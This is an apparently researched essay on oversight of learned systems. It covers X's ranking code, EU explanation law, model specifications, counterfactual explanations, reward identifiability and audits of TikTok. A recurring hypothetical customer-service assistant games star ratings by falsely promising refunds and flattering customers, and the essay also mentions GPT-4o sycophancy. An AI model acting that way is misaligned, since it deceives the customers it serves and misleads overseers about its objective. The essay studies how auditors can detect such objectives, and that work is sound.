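The 2023 release included a number for each reaction a post might get: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, and minus 369 for a report. A neural network estimated how likely the user was to react in each way, and the software multiplied each probability by its number and added up the results. (Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) puts a reply at 27 retweets, but on these figures it was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.)

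From these weights an outsider could work out that Twitter's system rewarded posts that started arguments, unless they carried even a small risk of being reported. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two reactions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185. A provocative political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.415, so it ranks higher even though the user is much less likely to like it. But a 0.1% chance that the user will report the political post lowers its score by 0.369, which puts it below the photo.

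The 2026 code no longer allows this calculation. X (2026) writes in its documentation that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which it adapted from the Grok-1 model. The transformer takes a user's past likes, replies and other activity and predicts 15 possible reactions to each post. The final score is still a weighted sum:

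Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

X states that likes, reposts and shares have positive weights and that blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones, but it did not publish the values. Engadget reported that X told users it had withheld them "for security reasons". Without the values, nobody outside X can tell whether many replies and a few blocks will raise or lower a post's ranking. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found that the January release also lacked the training data and the trained model.

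Researchers could still learn from the code which reactions count, that the system filters out posts more than a day old, and that it lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. They could also learn that a post's predicted reactions do not depend on which other posts the system is considering at the time, which is useful for planning experiments. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of allowing oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, could not reproduce the recommendations because he had the code to run the model but not the model itself. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, since a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever the code looks like.

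Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code had openly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, and measurements favouring Republicans over Democrats, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. Twitter's engineers said in 2023 that the labels for Musk and the two parties served only to collect statistics. Wiedemann added that the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That is plausible, given what the model predicts, but nobody can confirm or refute it from the release. Readers of the 2023 code could at least find a suspicious line and ask the company about it, but they can't do that for a preference that a network has learned from billions of clicks, because no line of code contains it.

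An overseer can learn little about an agent's learned objective from its code. In CoinRun, the agent that learned to run right could have the same training code, architecture and reward as an agent that learned to fetch the coin, and differ only in its trained weights.

Musk had promised a new release every four weeks. The next update in X's documentation is dated 15 May 2026, almost four months after the first. It added code for placing advertisements and classifying content, and a small trained model with two layers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Anyone can now run the whole process, invent a user's history and see which posts rank highest, which makes the mechanism much easier to study. But X calls the model a "mini" version, and it may not have learned to favour the same posts as the large model that fills people's feeds, so testing it may not explain the large model's decisions.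 The documentation also still gives the formula without any numbers.

### Giving reasons for what training decided

Article 27 requires reasons for the relative importance of the parameters, and its drafters seem to have had something like the 2023 list in mind. Somebody at Twitter chose a weight of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author engaged with. That person could explain that the company wanted to encourage conversation, and a critic could object that this also encourages quarrels.

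In Article 27, "parameter" means a criterion, such as which accounts a user follows. Engineers use the same word for the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A large model has billions of these, and nobody chose them individually. If a regulator asks why a user's interest in football counts for so much, X can truthfully say that people with that interest tended to click on football posts in the training data. That describes what caused the weighting, but no one at X decided how much football should count. The company could give the same kind of answer about any pattern the model had picked up, including one that would horrify its engineers.

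Which criteria matter most in a trained model can also change from one decision to the next. The football posts a user has liked may strongly affect the system's score for a match report but have no effect on its score for a recipe. A list of "most significant criteria" can therefore only be an average, with the same weakness as the flat line for late deliveries.

The company can still give reasons for the choices that produced the numbers: what the model should predict, whose behaviour it should learn from, and how much each prediction should count. People still decide how much each prediction counts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale went through the May code and found that it still uses the "engineer-tuned weighted sum", which now covers 22 actions. X could explain those weights under Article 27 as easily as Twitter could have explained the old ones. For the rest, the sensible reading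 of Article 27 is that a platform must justify how it trained the model.

That reading stretches the text, which mentions parameters but not training. It would also be lenient on platforms in one respect, because good reasons for a training method remain good even when the model has learned something else. But it would direct regulators to things that somebody can change, which the explanation "the data made it so" does not do.

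### Published statements of intended behaviour

Developers of language models publish another kind of system-level document, which describes how they want a model to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since May 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier, much shorter list of principles with a long constitution for its Claude models. These documents give detailed guidance on matters such as when a model should refuse a request and whose instructions take priority.

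Overseers need a document that states the objective the developer specified. With it, a regulator who sees a model refusing to discuss a medicine can check whether the developer intended that. Without it, the developer could dismiss any embarrassing behaviour as a fault, or claim that any convenient fault was deliberate policy.

What a model has learned can differ from what its developer specified, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before an update made the model sycophantic. Anyone who had relied on the document as an account of the model would have predicted the opposite.

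*SpecEval*, a 2025 paper by Ahmed Ahmed, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, measured how closely models follow their developers' specifications. The researchers broke each specification into separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developer's own models judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. A developer's own model is unlikely to be a hostile judge, so even a lenient test found real failures. But a judge from the same company may misread the specification in the same way as the model being tested, and developers have since replaced the models in the study. The results suggest that a specification predicts behaviour fairly well in ordinary cases but can't be relied on in any particular one.

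Specifications are weakest where their principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, also from 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios that forced a choice between two reasonable values and tested twelve leading models on them. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. If a specification calls for both kindness and candor, and a user shares a bad novel, training determines which the model favors. The retailer's specification has the same gap if it requires the assistant to be both reassuring and accurate.

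### Why explained decisions do not add up to an objective

An overseer might hope to avoid these difficulties by collecting a true explanation for every refusal and inferring the system's learned objectives from thousands of them.

Suppose 400 customers ask for refunds after the 30-day limit has passed. Half of them regularly leave ratings and half seldom do. The assistant makes an exception for 160 of the regular raters and for 20 of the others:

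| Customers past the 30-day limit | Requests | Exceptions made | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly leave ratings | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Seldom leave ratings | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The assistant refuses 20% of one group and 90% of the other, and seems to be using the retailer's money to get good ratings. An overseer who reads the explanations for all 220 refusals will conclude instead that it enforces the returns policy. Every explanation says that the customer asked too late, which is true and which each customer can check against her receipt. But each explanation covers only one refusal, and the overseer can't see the pattern without also looking at the late returns that the assistant accepted. Customers whose late returns were accepted are unlikely to ask why.

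The law has the same blind spot. Under the DSA, platforms must send their Article 17 statements to a public database, which holds billions of them, but a post that a platform leaves up produces no statement. A platform that enforced its spam rule strictly against critics and loosely against advertisers could still file an accurate statement for every removal. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to decisions that a person considers harmful, and the false promise of a refund is not a decision to refuse anything.

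Selbst and Powles reasoned from a system's general logic to its single results. Inferring the general logic from single results is much weaker. If the retailer had records of the exceptions and the customers' rating habits as well as the refusals, it could find the pattern above with simple arithmetic. But the overseer would then be building an account of the system from raw records, and the 220 explanations would have added almost nothing. Even a complete set of records can fit more than one objective. For example, perhaps the assistant is more lenient with regular raters because they also write more polite messages.

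### What each account offers an overseer

An account of the system and an account of one decision meet different parts of the four requirements, but neither explains much about where a learned objective came from. An account of the training process would explain this by describing what the developer rewarded, who gave the ratings and when, what data the developer used, and what it changed between versions.

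| Requirement | Account of the system | Account of one decision | Account of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the objective | Gives the specified objective | Gives the ground for one result | Shows which other objectives would have earned the same reward |
| Predict new behaviour | Works for fixed rules and known weights | Works for nearly identical cases | Points to situations that training never covered |
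| Locate what to change | Finds a faulty filter or weight | Finds a wrong fact or a misapplied rule | Finds a misleading reward or bad examples |
| Verify the change | Supplies the standard to test against | Supplies individual test cases | Shows whether the model has already seen the test |

The training column is the most valuable to the retailer because only the training record shows when customers gave their star ratings. An engineer who reads it can guess what may have gone wrong before seeing any bad conversations. The retailer can also use the record to exclude refund conversations the assistant was trained on when testing its repair, since a good result on those would mean very little.

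EU law comes closest to this in the AI Act's rules on technical documentation. Sovrano and colleagues count these rules as the first of three layers of explanation duties for high-risk systems. Annex IV requires a provider to record, among other things, what it designed the system to optimise for, how it trained the system and on which data. Regulators can demand this documentation, but customers cannot. The 2026 amendment postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Because the documentation covers what the designers meant the system to optimise for, a provider could complete it honestly without having looked for a learned objective.

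A perfect training record would not be enough to show what a system has learned either. Langosco and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained the CoinRun agent, and they still had to move the coin to find out.

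## Asking what would have changed the system's choice

Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed giving people whom an algorithm turns down a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, a loan applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if she had earned 5,000 euros more. This test is much like moving the coin in CoinRun. Anyone who can run a system can ask what would have changed its result, without seeing its code or weights. But an overseer who wants to know what a system pursues has to ask different questions from a loan applicant.

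### The smallest change that gives another result

Wachter and colleagues worked out the method in 2017. In their example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation describes only how the model's output depends on the facts it receives. To find one, a computer searches for an altered application, x′, that gets the wanted result, y′, while staying as close as possible to the real application, x:

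arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The term (f(x′) − y′)² is large when the model f gives the altered application x′ a result far from the wanted result y′. The distance d(x, x′) grows as the application changes. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second, and the computer repeats the search with a larger λ each time until the result is close enough to y′. This search adjusts the application instead of the model's weights, which training adjusts, so the same optimisation software can usually do both.

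The distance needs some way to compare a thousand euros with a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that factor typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, the typical gap between one person's value and the middle value. Changing a factor that varies a lot among applicants therefore adds little to the total. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most factors unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

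Suppose a lender scores its applicants like this and accepts anyone with at least 60 points:

Score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments

An applicant who earns 28,000 euros and has missed two payments scores 56 − 6 = 50. She is 10 points short, and each extra thousand euros adds 2 points, so she would pass if she earned 5,000 euros more. A clean payment record would raise her score only to 56, but she would pass if she also earned 2,000 euros more. If the typical gap is 8,000 euros for income and 1 for missed payments, the distance is 5/8 = 0.625 for the larger raise and 2/8 + 2/1 = 2.25 for the combination. The method therefore reports the larger raise.

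A poor choice of distance can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. When they used a plain squared distance and restricted race to its two recorded values, the search cut one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6 and raised another's from 2.7 to 8.4. With the distance above, the search left the grade averages unchanged and altered the test scores instead.

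It also changed the race of both black students in the sample to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the three white students, it changed only the test score. Someone who saw only those three explanations would have had no reason to suspect that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues rightly concluded that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the result, but one that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant.

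### Two scorers with the same explanation

The same thing can happen to the applicant with 50 points. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but also deducts 15 points from people in certain postcodes, though not in hers. She scores 50 there too and again needs 5,000 euros more. Both explanations are true, but neither shows whether the lender deducts points for postcode.

An investigator who sees only acceptances and refusals can't expose the penalty by changing the applicant's postcode alone, because she fails with either 50 or 35 points. The investigator has to both move her to a penalised postcode and raise her income to 33,000 euros. The plain scorer then accepts her with 60 points, and the scorer with the postcode penalty refuses her with 45. This altered application is farther from the real one than the nearest counterfactual is, but the investigator can use it to tell the two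 scorers apart.

Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics would usually uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions, and they never offered counterfactuals for that purpose. They also recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one.

### What paragraph 62 accepts

The CJEU endorsed the idea, though not the formula, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. The wording is cautious, as it concerns profiling of the kind in her case, presents this type of explanation as one option among others, and leaves the finding to the national court.

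Paragraph 62 may require more than Wachter and colleagues' method supplies, because "the extent" suggests an account of how much various changes would have mattered, and the method gives only the smallest change that would have altered the decision. A credit agency could comply more fully by showing what CK's score would have been at several incomes or addresses.

Paragraph 62 covers only variations in the personal data that the controller took into account. This is reasonable for CK, but it leaves out most of what an overseer would want to vary. The retailer's safety team might ask how its customer-service assistant would behave if customers rated it a week later or not at all, and neither change involves a fact about a customer.

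### Advice that stops working

People who receive a counterfactual usually assume it guarantees more than it does. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. Her bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She expects a pay rise of $5,000 a year and plans to save all of it and reapply in two years.

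Her plan depends on assumptions the bank has not confirmed. She assumes a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, which Günther and colleagues call monotonicity. She also assumes the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, which they call stability of the counterfactual. She may even assume that the bank gives similar applicants similar advice.

A simple model like the lender's formula satisfies all of these assumptions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, may satisfy none of them, because the boundary between acceptance and refusal can be jagged. In one illustration by Günther and colleagues, a person who works somewhat more hours is accepted, but working still more gets them refused again. The counterfactual was correct, but only for a narrow range of hours. The person who receives a counterfactual cannot tell which kind of model the bank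 uses, and an unscrupulous developer could even train a model to have unstable counterfactuals.

Günther and colleagues propose that the provider attach an explanation card listing the conditions under which its advice holds. In their sample card, based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger sum, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. The card also describes a group of similar applicants to whom the same advice applies.

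Such a card would be more useful to an overseer than the counterfactual alone, because it describes the model's behaviour across a whole region of cases. An overseer can draw new cases from that region and check whether the model behaves as described. The card also reveals odd behaviour. An overseer who read the sample card would want to know why opening a checking account might lead to someone being denied a loan. But the card covers only cases similar to the one decided, and the cases that expose a wrong objective may be very different.

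### Refusals with several reasons

Some explanations give a true reason for a refusal but don't tell the person enough to reverse it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to exclude it. A language model with access to the rules explained that the family's assets were too high. The family could bring its assets under the limit, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

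Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. When several reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation must cite at least one fact from each. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. For example, if two rules exclude someone because of her role in an organisation, changing that role removes both grounds for refusal.

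The study covered seven rule systems, including the rules for food assistance, student aid and access to software. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, citing only one failed in at least 95% of cases. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not measure how often real applicants meet the problem. Arunkumar also scored 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. Among explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left the person refused.

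Checking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped find these failures. One such check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A strong language model could spot them when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. The most capable models gave usable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but even models that reasoned at length often did worse when there were four or more reasons.

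Wachter and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it accepts only changes that reverse the result. For the housing applicants, it would have to change both the assets and the home. This is a good argument for computing counterfactuals from the decision system itself instead of asking a language model to describe the reasons.

An AI system's behaviour can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the retailer's assistant makes false promises both because they earn high ratings and because its instructions tell it to keep conversations short. If the engineers remove the ratings and the promises continue, they may conclude that the ratings were not a cause. The promises would stop only if the engineers changed both the ratings and the instructions.

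### Why the nearest change may be hard to find

Computing the nearest counterfactual can be impractical for complicated models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the mathematical results and finds that the problem is NP-hard for combinations of models and for most single models. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the running time growing explosively as the model gets larger, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The paper also proves that in many settings it is hard even to get close to the smallest change. Exceptions include decision trees and monotonic models such as the lender's formula, in which each factor, such as income or missed payments, can only push the decision in one direction.

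Most software therefore finds a change that works without guaranteeing that it is the smallest. An applicant might be told that she needs 9,000 euros more when 5,000 would do. An overseer has less reason to care about the exact minimum, but cannot treat a failed search as proof. If engineers look for a small change to a conversation that makes the assistant lie and find none, one may still exist. The hardness results concern the worst cases, however, and an ordinary search may do well on many real models.

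### From a decision to an objective

A credit model turns one application into one score, but a conversation with the assistant has many steps, and a reply that looks strange by itself may make sense as part of a plan. For this reason, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) argues that researchers cannot simply apply the usual definition of a counterfactual to systems trained by trial and error. Such a system might have acted differently if either the facts or its goal had been different.

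The assistant that falsely promised a refund might have opened an investigation instead if the payment record had been clearer, or if it had been trying to solve problems rather than win ratings. Engineers can test the effect of the record by editing it. But editing the conversation can't give the assistant a different objective, so they have to infer its objective from its behaviour, which is consistent with many objectives.

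Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described its central difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Even if an agent pursues its objective perfectly, many different reward functions would make its behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a constant reward gives every outcome the same number, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That rules out the constant reward, but a wide margin doesn't prove that the agent has that objective.

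Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, had shown in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a developer can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward function without changing the best behaviour. This is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the original reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The agent gains a situation's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so the bonuses cancel out along the way.

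Suppose the assistant earns 10 for solving a refund problem and nothing for anything else, with no discounting of later rewards. If we assign a potential of 4 to having an investigation open and 0 to every other situation, opening an investigation earns 4 and closing it loses 4. An assistant that investigates and solves the problem gets 4 + 10 − 4 = 10, and one that opens an investigation and abandons it gets 4 − 4 = 0. Both totals are the same as before. The best behaviour is also the same, although an overseer who read the new reward function might think that the assistant valued investigations for their own sake.

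### When the uncertainty matters

An overseer does not have to settle every ambiguity of this kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions various kinds of evidence can distinguish, assuming unlimited data. They call a reward function partially identifiable when the evidence narrows down the candidates but leaves more than one. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every remaining candidate leads to the same answer:

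if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Here f(R) is the evidence that an agent with reward R would produce, and g(R) is what the investigator wants to know. If g(R) is the best behaviour under R, potential shaping does no harm, because it never changes that behaviour. If the retailer wants to know only whether its assistant will make false promises, it can ignore differences between candidates that predict the same promises.

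The ambiguity in CoinRun was harmful. As Skalse and colleagues point out, observing an agent in one environment places no limit on the reward for events that cannot happen there. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was compatible with any reward for reaching an end with no coin. Once the researchers moved the coin, that reward determined what the agent did.

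Reward functions that explain an expert's past behaviour equally well may recommend different actions in a new setting. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) want to reproduce the expert's behaviour in new settings, so they need a rule for choosing what to do. An overseer should instead keep the candidate reward functions separate, because a setting in which they recommend different actions is a good place to test the system.

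### When the system may also make mistakes

More varied tests reduce the ambiguity if the system reliably chooses what is best for its objective. Real systems make mistakes, and this creates a worse problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's subject was human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. As Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe it, behaviour has two hidden parts: a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the agent's skill and bias. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An assistant that always reassures customers could therefore be any of these:

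- an assistant that values reassurance and always chooses the best action for its objective
- an assistant that dislikes reassurance and always chooses the worst action for its objective
- an assistant that values nothing and reassures customers out of fixed habit

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't justify dismissing the assistant that always fails, though most people would dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a short addition to the program that describes them, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The simplest explanations tend to be degenerate ones, such as pure habit. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

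Watching the agent in more situations does not remove this ambiguity, because an explanation and its exact opposite predict the same action everywhere. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the difference is harmless if the overseer only wants to predict the present system. It matters when the developer changes the planner. If the retailer moves its assistant to a more capable model and the objective carries over, an assistant that sought high ratings should get better at earning them, but one that had been seeking low ratings and failing would get better at displeasing customers.

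That possibility is far-fetched, but the retailer faces a realistic version of the same problem when it has to tell whether the assistant was competently pursuing ratings or innocently misread a payment record. To do so, it has to assume something about the assistant's competence, which it can support by first checking that the assistant reads such records correctly when nothing is at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, so an overseer should at least write them down.

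### Comparing two courses of action

Counterfactuals can also help people understand a reward function, if they have one to examine. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposed showing a person two short sequences of actions that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the person can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. A whole sequence shows the value of a plan, which changing a single moment might not show.

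Wehner and colleagues tested this in a simulated burning building, a grid in which an agent rescues seven people and can fight the fire. They trained an expert agent on a known reward and recorded 1,000 of its runs. They used a learning algorithm to infer a new reward function from these runs, then set out to explain it. For each run of an agent trained on that function, they searched for an alternative sequence that would make an informative comparison. They scored the alternatives on six criteria, including how much the rewards differed, how similar the two sequences were, and how short they were.

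They used a neural network instead of asking people, training it on 800 of these comparisons and having it predict the rewards for sequences it had not seen. It received 46 facts about each sequence, such as how many people the agent had saved. The network learned most from comparisons found by the most thorough search and much less from random ones. But the correlation between its predictions and the true rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% (0.60²) of the variation in the true rewards. The thorough search was also slow, taking almost 15 seconds per comparison, against 0.04 seconds for a random one.

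The result depends on one reward function in one small environment, and Wehner and colleagues note that the function was noisy. They also did not show that people would learn what the network learned. Their findings on the criteria are still interesting for an overseer. Giving more weight to a large difference in reward was most strongly associated with informative comparisons. Similarity between the sequences helped less, and shortness hardly helped the network, although it might help a person.

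Later work applied similar comparisons to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Junqi Jiang and colleagues altered chosen qualities of a reply and observed whether the reward model's preference between two replies changed. *RATE* (2024), by David Reber and colleagues, addressed a weakness of this approach. When a language model rewrites a reply to make it friendlier, it may also correct the grammar, and the reward may rise because of the correction. Reber and colleagues had the model rewrite the reply again to restore the original tone, then compared the two rewrites, so that both had the same corrections.

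The retailer could use these methods if it trained a reward model to predict star ratings. Its engineers could take an honest reply about a stuck refund, change it to falsely promise the money, and compare the two versions' scores. A higher score for the false promise would reveal a fault in the reward before the assistant learned from it. But the comparison would show only what training rewards, so the engineers would also have to test the assistant itself.

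### Choosing cases on which the objectives disagree

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant seeks high ratings and a 90% chance that it tries to solve problems. The engineers write a conversation about a stuck refund in which the assistant must choose between a flattering reply that solves nothing and a tedious investigation. They estimate that an assistant seeking ratings would choose flattery 80% of the time. One that tries to solve problems would do so only 5% of the time, by mistake. If the assistant chooses flattery, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it seeks ratings:

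(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64

One reply has raised the probability from 10% to 64%. A second flattering choice in an independent test would raise it to about 97%. If the assistant had investigated the first time, the probability would have fallen to about 2%.

Now suppose a customer asks when her parcel will arrive, and either kind of assistant would give the correct date 95% of the time. A correct answer leaves the probability at 10%, since (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.10, and a thousand such answers would not change it. The assistant's long record of satisfactory conversations therefore provides very little evidence about its objective.

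The 64% depends on the engineers' estimates. If the payment record is so confusing that an assistant trying to solve problems would reassure the customer 40% of the time, the same flattering reply raises the probability only to 18%. A good test therefore makes innocent mistakes unlikely, for instance by stating plainly in the record that no money has gone out. The engineers also have to vary their tests, because ten reworded copies of one conversation are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

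The calculation also assumes that there are only two possible objectives. If the assistant may instead have learned to soothe worried customers, the engineers also need a test with the delayed rating:

| Test conversation | Tries to solve problems | Seeks high ratings | Soothes worried customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a delivery date | Gives the date | Gives the date | Gives the date |
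| Stuck refund, rating straight away | Investigates | Promises the money | Promises the money |
| Stuck refund, rating a week later | Investigates | Investigates | Promises the money |
| Stuck refund, customer asks for an investigation | Investigates | Investigates | Investigates |

The last row is probably the nearest counterfactual to the original false promise. Adding one short request to the customer's message would make the assistant investigate, which would be useful advice for a customer. But all three assistants would respond to the request the same way, so it would not help the engineers tell them apart. Delaying the rating is a much larger change to the assistant's situation, but it distinguishes an assistant that seeks ratings from one that soothes people.

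An overseer should therefore start with the rival objectives and look for a case where they would lead to different choices, whether or not it resembles anything the system has met before. The account of training is a good source of candidate objectives. In auditing experiments, investigators search a model for a hidden objective and cannot rely on having the right candidate in advance. If the assistant has learned an objective that none of the retailer's engineers has thought of, the engineers may run every test in the table and still settle on the wrong objective.

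## Checking that an explanation is true of the system that acted

An overseer can test a system directly to see how it behaves, but most explanations come from the company that runs the system or from the system itself, and they may be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the result. An unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible enough to satisfy every reader.

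### The explanation that contradicted CK's refusal

CK, the Austrian phone customer, seems to have received an unfaithful explanation. Dun & Bradstreet Austria said it had weighted her data equally and that her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling actually used had rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the company's information was contrary to the facts. The company could have given this information without lying, because a credit agency can calculate one score for the people it rates and others for its clients, as SCHUFA has done in Germany, and then explain the wrong one.

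The Vienna court also reasoned that if the GDPR gave people no way to check what a company told them, any company could supply incorrect information, and the right of access would be useless.

CK could redo the calculation with the formula and values that the court's expert wanted the company to disclose, and see whether it gave her score. But a company could pass that test with a formula it had invented afterwards. Suppose a company's real rule is 2 points for every thousand euros of income, minus 15 points for people in certain postcodes. A woman in one of those postcodes who earns 30,000 euros scores 60 − 15 = 45. The company could tell her that it gives 1.5 points per thousand euros and ignores postcodes. That also gives 45, so she couldn't tell from redoing the calculation that the formula was false.

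The expert's list of other scores, produced by the same rule within six months of CK's, guards against this. In the example, the list might include a man who also earns 30,000 euros but lives elsewhere. He scored 60, but the invented formula gives him 45, so his entry alone is enough to show that the formula wasn't the rule used.

This check works only if the list shows other people's data as well as their scores, so the Vienna court asked whether a company could disguise those people's identities or show the list only to a court. But the company compiles the list and could leave out entries that don't fit the rule. Even a perfect match would not prove that the phone operator had received a score calculated by this rule.

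### How the Court of Justice answered

Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, would have given CK a right to information that let her check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the company's method and its result. He also thought she should get a concise account in plain language, without the algorithm. AlgoSoc (2024), commenting on his opinion, asked how a company could satisfy both demands. The question is fair, because the expert's list would let CK check the explanation but is not concise.

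The CJEU divided the problem into parts instead of adopting the Advocate General's test (paragraphs 63 to 65). CK can use the general right of access in Article 15(1), rather than the right to an explanation, to check whether her personal data are correct. If the contradiction arose because Dun & Bradstreet had never sent her the profile it made for the phone operator, she can obtain that profile under the same right of access. If the two results differ, the company must explain the difference, including the procedure and principles behind the result actually used.

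A false explanation breaches the GDPR because the company must describe what it "actually applied". Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, calls legal rights to explanation weak because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. After this judgment, that is too strong a claim about the law, but it still fairly describes what people can enforce. If an explanation is doubtful, the remedy is another explanation from the same company, and the Court's formal answer (paragraph 66) gives CK no way to test either one.

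The Vienna court had also asked whether an authority or court could check the accuracy of material that CK was not allowed to see. The CJEU told the authority or court to weigh the competing interests, but it did not say that anyone must check the material's accuracy. A data protection authority could probably check it under its Article 58 powers, but CK has no guarantee that it will.

CK at least could see that something was wrong. If the company had invented a low income score, she would probably have believed it.

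### What TikTok and its auditors checked

TikTok has given users reasons for recommending particular videos, and outsiders can check some of these reasons without the company's help. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's reasons with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment. It also always included some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country.

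A comment that nobody wrote can't have caused a recommendation, so the reason was false. But checking a reason against the account's history can only refute it, not confirm it. If the account had commented on cooking videos, the reason would have matched its history, but TikTok might still have recommended more of them only because the account had watched the earlier ones to the end.

To find out whether a user's action affects what a recommender shows, researchers can run two accounts that differ only in that action. Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) did this for watching, liking and following in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers also ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, to learn how much two feeds differ by chance. Watching a video for longer had the strongest effect.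 The researchers then used GDPR requests to obtain TikTok's own records of the accounts, which suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the likes and follows. Without those records, they might have concluded that liking a video has little effect, when TikTok may not have counted the likes.

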